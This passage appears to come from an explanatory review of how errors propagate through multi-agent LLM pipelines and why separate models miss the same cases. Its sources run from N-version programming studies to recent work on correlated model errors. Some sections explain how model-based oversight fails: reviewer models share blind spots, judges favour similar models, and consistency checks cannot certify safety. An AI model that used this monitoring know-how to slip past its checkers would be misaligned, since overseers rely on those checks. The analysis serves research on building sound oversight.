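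More capable models found more of the errors at the first stage, where errors are easiest to see. Without reference figures, Llama 3 70B found 51.4%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. All of them spotted altered percentages better than altered dollar amounts, because a cost that is 15% too high can still look plausible for a large company. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 also tended to miss the same errors. Of the 346 errors, 45 were missed by both models, about twice the 23 expected if their misses were independent.

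### Where to place the checks

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline, this time using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every agent. The first had no checks, and the second ran a number-matching program at the end. The third ran the same program after every handover, marked any wrong figure and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct one.

| Result | No check | One check at the end | Check after every handover |
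|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The researchers conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but the versions also differed in what the check could do. The final check could only flag errors, and no agent came after it to act on the warnings, so it could hardly have reduced the number of errors in the report. In the first experiment, similar number matching found 67.1% of the errors in the final text. A final check that could block a report or send it back might therefore have prevented many errors from reaching a reader.

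The experiment shows the value of catching an error while another agent can still correct it. Catching errors would be harder in a real pipeline, which would have to find the right figures in the source documents, whereas the program in this experiment already had them. The experiment also didn't include errors below 5%, and some of these might slip through because the program allowed differences of up to 2% for rounding.

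Checking at every handover seemed to lower the quality of the writing, which scored 3.93, compared with 4.44 for the version with a final check. In 87 of the program's 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. Only one intervention rejected a correct value, so false alarms don't explain the lower score. The evaluator scored only whether a report was internally consistent, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. The score is also noisy, since the versions with no check and with a final check differ by 0.28 points, although a final check changes nothing in the report and should not improve the writing.

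### How likely an error is to escape

From the version with three checks, Singh and Pawar calculated an escape probability for each handover: 24.6% for raw facts, 48.3% for derived claims and 89.3% for narrative. They read the last number as evidence that errors embedded in prose are almost impossible to recover. However, each probability is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier checks had already helped to remove. By the third check only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text, so it could not have flagged more than that. The last column below counts only the errors that were still present:

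| Handover | Form of the error | Published escape probability | Errors still in the text | Share of these that escaped the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | Raw fact | 24.6% | 96.8% | about 22% |
| Analyst to Writer | Derived | 48.3% | 70.2% | about 26% |
| Writer to Reviewer | Narrative | 89.3% | 24.6% | about 57% |

Errors become harder to catch once the Writer has worked on them, but the check still found more than 40% of those that remained.

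The researchers also multiply the three published probabilities to predict how many errors survive, which gives 10.6%. This is valid only if the probability at each check applies to the errors that escaped the earlier checks. But the first check alone flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the prediction. A smaller share, 16.2%, survived in the final report because some of the errors that no check flagged dropped out anyway.

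The later checks were still useful, because the agents often repeated errors after the first warning. The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, but 70.2% of all planted errors still appeared in the Analyst's text, so at least 46% must have reappeared after a warning. After the second check, the share in the text fell to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% at the same point in the pipeline without checks. Singh and Pawar advise designers with a limited budget to start with the first handover. That is reasonable if the next agent reliably follows the correction, but they did not test a pipeline with only the first check.

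### Agents that revise one another's answers

Errors can also shrink as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer the same question in turn, in 500 runs on ten subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Unlike the agents in the financial pipeline, each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. They split each answer into single factual claims and scored the answer for hallucination from 0 to 1, based on how well its claims matched reference facts and on another model's judgement.

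In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also matched claims between successive answers and report that the next model corrected or weakened 54.6% of the tracked claims and made 7.3% worse. These chains therefore appear to include a good deal of repair.

The score may, however, have fallen because the later models happened to score lower, rather than because the chain grew longer. The published averages for each position are identical to the averages for particular models, which means that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the order of the models or using the same model at every position.

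In the chains of three, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even though the hallucination score improved. One reason may be that 15.2% of the tracked claims were deletions or overcorrections, in which a later model dropped a claim or wrongly changed a true one. An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, but it may also omit something important. If an agent removed an uncertain note about warfarin from a medical summary, the hallucination score might improve, but the summary would lose its warning about a drug interaction.

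### Predicting the response of the whole from its parts

Planting errors in every possible arrangement of agents would take a lot of work. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), that measures how each agent responds to an error and then calculates how the whole system will respond.

REPA starts by running the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another LLM, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent. It scores how much the agent's input and output have changed on a scale from 0 to 1, separately for four kinds of error: factual mistakes, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task. From many such pairs, REPA estimates two tables of numbers for each agent v:

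change in input = Aᵥ × (changes in the source and in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = Mᵥ × (change in input).

Aᵥ describes how much of an error reaches the agent, and Mᵥ describes how much of it the agent passes on. Both tables can also link different kinds of error, for example when a factual mistake in the input leads to an irrelevant output.

With a single kind of error, the calculation is simple multiplication. Suppose a planted error changes the Analyst's input by 0.6, and the Analyst passes on half of any change. Its output then changes by 0.3. If 90% of that reaches the Writer's input and the Writer passes on 80%, the final text changes by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.22. When an error can reach the end by several routes, REPA adds the changes from each route. It treats a loop in which agents revise their work for a fixed number of rounds as a longer chain, with each round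 as a new set of steps.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a vote and a debate, with three Qwen models. For each combination of arrangement, error type and entry point, they compared REPA's predicted response with the measured one. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean REPA had put all the combinations in the right order. A simpler method that estimated the final change from the planted one, without using the agents in between, reached 0.47.

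The 0.84 shows that measurements of single agents can help identify which systems react most strongly to an error, but not how often those systems will fail. REPA predicts how much the final text changes, which does not determine how harmful the change is, since a heavily altered text can still reach the right conclusion and a single wrong digit can be dangerous. The size of the response was also much harder to predict than the order of the systems. REPA's average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. In a further test on ten subjects, the rank correlation for photosynthesis questions was high, at 0.82, but the average error was 0.39.

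The measurements are uncertain. The observer agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors (0.87 out of 1) but less well on hallucinations (0.60). That comparison used a different scoring method from the prediction tests. In the prediction tests, the observer also received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence. REPA also needs the size of the original error to make a prediction, so it cannot warn of an error that nobody has noticed.

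In the same experiments, the effect of an error depended on where it entered. When every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents can often outweigh one that was misled, but not if they all start from the same wrong document.

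The most accurate system was also not always the most robust. Among the examples Yu and colleagues highlight, a Qwen2.5-14B system with feedback rounds had the smallest drop in accuracy, from 34% to 28%, when all agents received the error. The same model in a mesh, where agents exchange messages freely, fell from 38% to 8%.

REPA may be more useful for deciding where to make repairs. In one experiment, the researchers disabled some of the agents and used each repair method to restore one of them. Choosing the agent with REPA raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. In another, they gave retrieved documents to one agent selected with REPA. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with using no documents, and increased token use by 16%.

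### Five ways to arrange agents

Whether extra agents help also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised design, the agents debate with one another. The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some direct exchanges between agents.

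The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. They used the same tools and instructions throughout and gave every design the same overall budget for reasoning. The table shows the average success rate of the single agent and the relative change with two of the other designs:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
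|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The extremes of +80.8% and −70.0% are relative to the single agent's performance. In percentage points, the centralised design gained 28 on financial analysis, and the independent design lost 40 on planning. Adding agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all the tasks and designs.

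Judging from the records of individual runs, the results may differ so much because financial questions can be divided among agents, while each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. On a financial question, one agent can study regulation, another company filings and a third operations, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent can craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages about them.

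Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to help less once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, but it was not a strict rule. On office tasks, the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the debating agents still did 5.6% better. Their formula for choosing a design picked the best one for 87% of the configurations they had held back. It did worse on three newer models, where it picked the hybrid design every time although another design always did better.

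### The 17-fold error amplification

People most often quote this study for its finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This can't mean that they fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks on average.

Kim and colleagues define two different measures. The task-level measure divides the error rate of a multi-agent system by that of the single agent, which is what most readers would expect. The 17.2 belongs to the trace-level measure, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The researchers derived it from the number of tokens in the agents' execution traces, the step-by-step records of what they did. They put the task-level measure at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates give even smaller differences:

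| Design | Success rate | Error rate | Error rate relative to the single agent | Trace-level measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The decentralised design scored 7.8 on the trace-level measure but made slightly fewer errors than the single agent. After the researchers accounted for other features of the systems, such as efficiency, the trace-level measure by itself had no significant effect on success. The paper's wording encourages the misreading by describing individual mistakes in the independent design as cascading to the final output.

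The independent design is also a poor test of redundancy. Its final step only joined the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. If two agents gave the right figure and one gave a wrong figure, all three went into the final output. The agents also shared a budget that the single agent had to itself. The finding is therefore weak evidence about systems in which independent agents vote on an answer.

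### Kinds of failure in the traces

A success rate cannot show whether a system failed because an agent made a mistake, misunderstood another agent or overlooked an error. For this, researchers read the traces. Kim and colleagues built on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. MAST distinguishes 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, and annotators who used it agreed closely on how to label them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The failures fall into three groups, and the financial pipeline can illustrate each of them:

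- **Specification failures** come from the way someone set up the task or the roles. The Reviewer's instructions asked only for a check of internal consistency, so it could do its job exactly as described and still approve a false figure.
- **Misalignment between agents** arises when one agent ignores or misunderstands another. An example is the Writer that receives a corrected figure but leaves a gap in the text.
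- **Verification failures** occur when a check is missing, incomplete or wrong, as when a reviewer with access to the filings approves the $71.2 billion without looking it up.

The right remedy depends on the group. A more capable Reviewer would not help much if it still had no access to the filings, and giving it that access would not help if the Writer did not apply its corrections.

For their own analysis, Kim and colleagues counted four more specific kinds of error. They give these rates, with some values missing for the hybrid design:

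| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
| Coordination failures | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Independent agents made each of the first three kinds of error about as often as the baseline, because no agent saw another's work. An orchestrator or a debate reduced all three. Errors of omitted context, where an agent loses track of a fact that it or another agent had established, fell the most, and numerical errors fell much less. An orchestrator cannot restore a fact that none of its agents has read, such as the warfarin in the hospital example.

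## Why separate models miss the same cases

Two models can miss the same hazard even if they never exchange a message. They may have read the same incomplete record or learned the same mistake in training, or the case may be hard for any model.

### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of hazardous cases that both reviewers miss. The earlier formula for two equally accurate reviewers extends to reviewers with different miss rates, p₁ for A and p₂ for B. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

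joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The formula comes from scoring each reviewer 1 for every case they miss and 0 for every case they catch. The covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for the joint miss rate gives the formula, in which p₁p₂ is the rate for independent errors and the remaining term is the extra overlap.

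Suppose each reviewer misses 2% of hazards and ρ is 0.3. Independent errors would give a joint rate of 0.04%. The extra overlap is 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.59%, which brings the joint rate to 0.63%, about 16 times the independent figure. The same correlation matters much less when the reviewers are inaccurate:

| Miss rate of each reviewer | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate if ρ = 0.3 | Ratio |
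|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.63% | 16 |
| 0.2% | 0.0004% | 0.06% | 151 |

If reviewers A and B each miss a share p of cases, and their misses have correlation ρ, then B misses a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the cases that A missed. As p falls toward zero, this share approaches ρ. Cutting both miss rates tenfold therefore cuts the rate at which both miss the same case only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if their errors were independent.

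The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, min(p₁, p₂), because every case that both reviewers miss is one that the better reviewer misses. If A misses 10% of cases and B misses 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% if their errors are independent and can be at most 5%. At that maximum, ρ is 0.69 rather than 1 because A also misses cases that B catches. When miss rates differ, a correlation well below 1 can therefore mean that A catches none of B's misses.

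### Variation in difficulty

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification without communicating. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority output. This should make failures very rare if the versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work does not lead to independent failures. They imagined drawing each version at random from all the programs that teams might write. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on case x. Two versions drawn separately both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². To find the joint failure rate, average this over all cases. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

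joint failure rate = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate of a single version. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than their individual rates suggest.

For example, suppose that 60 of 1,000 hazardous cases are hard. Each version misses a third of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, so its miss rate is 2%. On any given case, the two versions' errors are independent, so both miss a ninth of the hard cases. That is about 6.7 cases, or 0.67% of the total, and ρ is about 0.32. If someone doesn't know which cases are hard, a miss by one version tells them that the case is hard, and the chance that the other version also misses it rises from 2% to 33%.

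Eckhardt and Lee gave a similar example with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The difference comes from the shared condition, since neither coin affects the other.

Because of this effect, a majority vote can need many more versions to be reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a single version fails on 0.02% of inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, getting below one in a billion would take 17 versions. Where more than half of all possible versions fail on a case, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

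### Versions built by different methods

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain, each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

joint failure rate = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Take the 1,000 cases again, with 60 hard for method A and 60 hard for method B:

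| Cases that are hard for both methods | Cases that both versions miss | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.7 | 0.67% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 0.33% |
| 3.6 (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in data from one experiment. They had found a negative correlation in another, but that case was contrived.

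A different method can also be too inaccurate to help. Suppose method B's misses are uncorrelated with A's, but B misses 40% of hazards. Together, A and B then miss 0.8%, more than the 0.67% that two versions built by method A would miss. Diversity can have other drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

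### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs. The researchers counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

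Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the test. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson had already refined the specification after an earlier experiment, so they blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry.

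In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote objections from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students. The critics called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and said the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

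Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Their critics had not tested whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance. A NASA study of 20 programs did test this, using methods close to those of the later UCLA experiment, and also rejected independence.

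This reply answers the criticism of the statistics well, but it does not show how large the overlap would be in professional software. Knight and Leveson did not claim that redundancy was useless, and in their data the average failure rate fell from 0.07% for one program to about 0.004% for a majority vote of three. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

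### The same test with coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, across five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs from different agent systems and in different programming languages also shared failures.

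Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no observed failures. The other 5,452 groups must therefore have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program. Voting gave little protection when a majority of the programs in a group shared a fault.

### The common-cause model

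Reliability engineers often use a simpler description of shared failures, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a common cause that disables every part at once, such as a flood that reaches all the pumps in a plant. The remaining failures are independent. For n identical parts with failure rate p, the chance that all fail on the same case is approximately

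βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

With p = 2% and β = 0.3, two parts fail together on 0.6% + (1.4%)², or about 0.62% of cases. This is close to the 0.63% from the correlation formula, because β and ρ are nearly equal when failures are rare. But the models diverge when there are more parts:

| Model, with a 2% miss rate for each part | Both of two parts miss | All three parts miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
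| Hard cases, each part missing a third of them | 0.67% | 0.22% |
| Common cause, β = 0.3 | 0.62% | 0.60% |

A third component catches two-thirds of the remaining misses if the shared misses come from hard cases, but almost none if they come from a common cause that disables every component. Pairwise correlations therefore don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Researchers have to measure the all-wrong rate, which is the share of cases that every model gets wrong.

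### Shared mistakes in language models

Most research on language models has used multiple-choice questions, where two models can be wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. (This is a different team from the one that compared arrangements of agents.) When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

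| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, but 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models.

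These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used as ρ in the joint-miss formula. In a screening task with only two verdicts, "safe" and "dangerous", two models that both miss a hazard always give the same wrong answer.

Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers look much more plausible than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models whose training has little in common can still choose the same plausible wrong option, just as programmers who have never met can mishandle the same difficult input.

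Kim, Garg and colleagues also studied job applications, where overlapping rejections can exclude a person from every employer. They simulated firms that each invited the top quarter of applicants to interview. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would receive no invitation (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the share was around 20%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

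### Similarity and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If two actual models with that accuracy agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

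The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's result, which concerns why errors overlap at all rather than why the overlap grows with capability. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the study did not establish what causes the trend.

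Better models can miss fewer cases together even when their errors are more correlated. In an invented example, two older models each miss 20% of hazards with a correlation of 0.2, and two newer ones each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.5. The share of hazards that both models miss falls from 7.2% to 2.6%. However, the second model now misses 53% of the hazards that the first one missed, up from 36%, so adding it helps less.

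Similarity also distorts the scores one model gives another. Goel and colleagues asked models to judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, more similar models received higher scores even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

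### Repeated answers and different models

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates errors that vary from answer to answer from those that a model makes every time. Small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. Repeated answers to the same question varied almost independently around their average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, but the average was often wrong. Across questions, the errors of two answers correlated at about 0.9 on three of four data sets if they came from the same model, and at 0.56 to 0.60 if they came from different models.

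In Eckhardt and Lee's model, answers can be independent on each question and still correlate strongly across questions. Asking the same model again averages out its random variation but leaves its usual error. Using a different model removes part of that error. Models from the same family were not detectably more correlated with each other than with other models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in their forecasts on 568 questions. Forecasting errors are also likely to correlate because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. The comparison figure for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other research and may involve different questions.

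### False agreement between two models

For oversight, the important question is how often two models accept the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, on subjects such as reading comprehension, film reviews and common misconceptions. The paper's false-agreement rate is the share of false claims that both models accept, which is the same as the joint miss rate for false claims.

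The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They measured its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With thresholds adjusted so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% with the models' own answers and 9.1% with one type of probe.

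The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The false agreement that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. When the better probe was wrong, a second probe disagreed with it only about two-fifths of the time on average. The models did not reason before answering, so the figures may not apply to models that do.

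### The consistency floor

Measuring false agreement normally requires the correct answers, which a working system often lacks. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a minimum without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is greater. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has certainly accepted a false one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor:

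consistency floor ≤ false-agreement rate.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so its answers don't contradict each other.

A hospital could ask two models to judge both "this combination is safe" and "this combination is dangerous". If both models mark both statements as true, staff know without an expert's verdict that neither model is reliable on that case. But if both models mark only the first statement as true, the check detects no error, even if both are wrong. A minimum error count of zero is therefore no evidence of safety. A model that has learned to be consistent may make just as many mistakes without ever contradicting itself.

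After the researchers removed a general tendency to say "yes", the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of false agreements in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2–11% were. The method's guarantee also holds only if the claims in each pair are exact opposites, so that one must be true and the other false.

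Gorbett and colleagues also used correct answers to train a detector to find false claims among those that two models accepted. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31–48% were false, compared with 5–18% of a random sample. The detector was much less accurate on datasets it had not seen in training. A detector that used only one model's activity worked as well as one that used both, and an ordinary truth probe worked better still. This suggests looking for shared errors with a more accurate probe instead of searching for signals specific to agreement between models.

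### Why a different family helped so little

Designers often choose a checker from a different family in the hope that it will make different mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the correlation between errors but hardly changed false agreement. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which put the pairs from different families at a disadvantage. The table therefore covers only the other three families:

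| Type of probe | Pairing | Error correlation | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

This may seem to conflict with the first calculation in this section, where correlation increased the joint miss rate 16-fold. The difference comes mainly from the individual miss rates. The mass-mean probes accepted about 21% of false claims, so two of them would often be wrong together even if their errors were independent. Here is what the formula gives for equally accurate reviewers:

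| Miss rate of each reviewer | ρ = 0.36 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 10.4% | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 0.75% | 0.63% | 0.04% |

Correlation between reviewers matters most when their individual miss rates are low. Removing it entirely would cut joint misses by a little more than half at a miss rate of 21%, and by about 95% at 2%. But using models from different families only lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30, which would cut joint misses by about 16% even at the 2% miss rate. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing the actual pair is much more informative than knowing its families.

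Using different models can still be better than using the same one repeatedly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs that 12 models had written for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. Gorbett and colleagues' same-family pairs already contained two different models, so using different families made less difference.

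Designers can also look for differences in how models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. To estimate how many patterns two models' answers shared, they measured how much better the answers compressed together than separately, after accounting for their length and the characters they used. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers once the researchers accounted for these patterns. When they used the measure to choose groups of five models, majority voting gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in equally capable groups.

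### Shared training and shared inputs

Separate models can make the same errors because they learned the same things or because they receive the same prompt, documents or tool results. Replacing a model does not correct a faulty document. In the coding-agent experiment, Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were particularly hard or ambiguous. Every agent had received that specification, so a clearer one might prevent errors that changing the model would not.

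Shared prompts can also link errors across questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently. A link appeared when all questions in a run used the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. If a pipeline reuses one prompt, its mistakes may therefore cluster in particular runs, so a good result from a single run is weaker evidence than the same number of independent answers would be.

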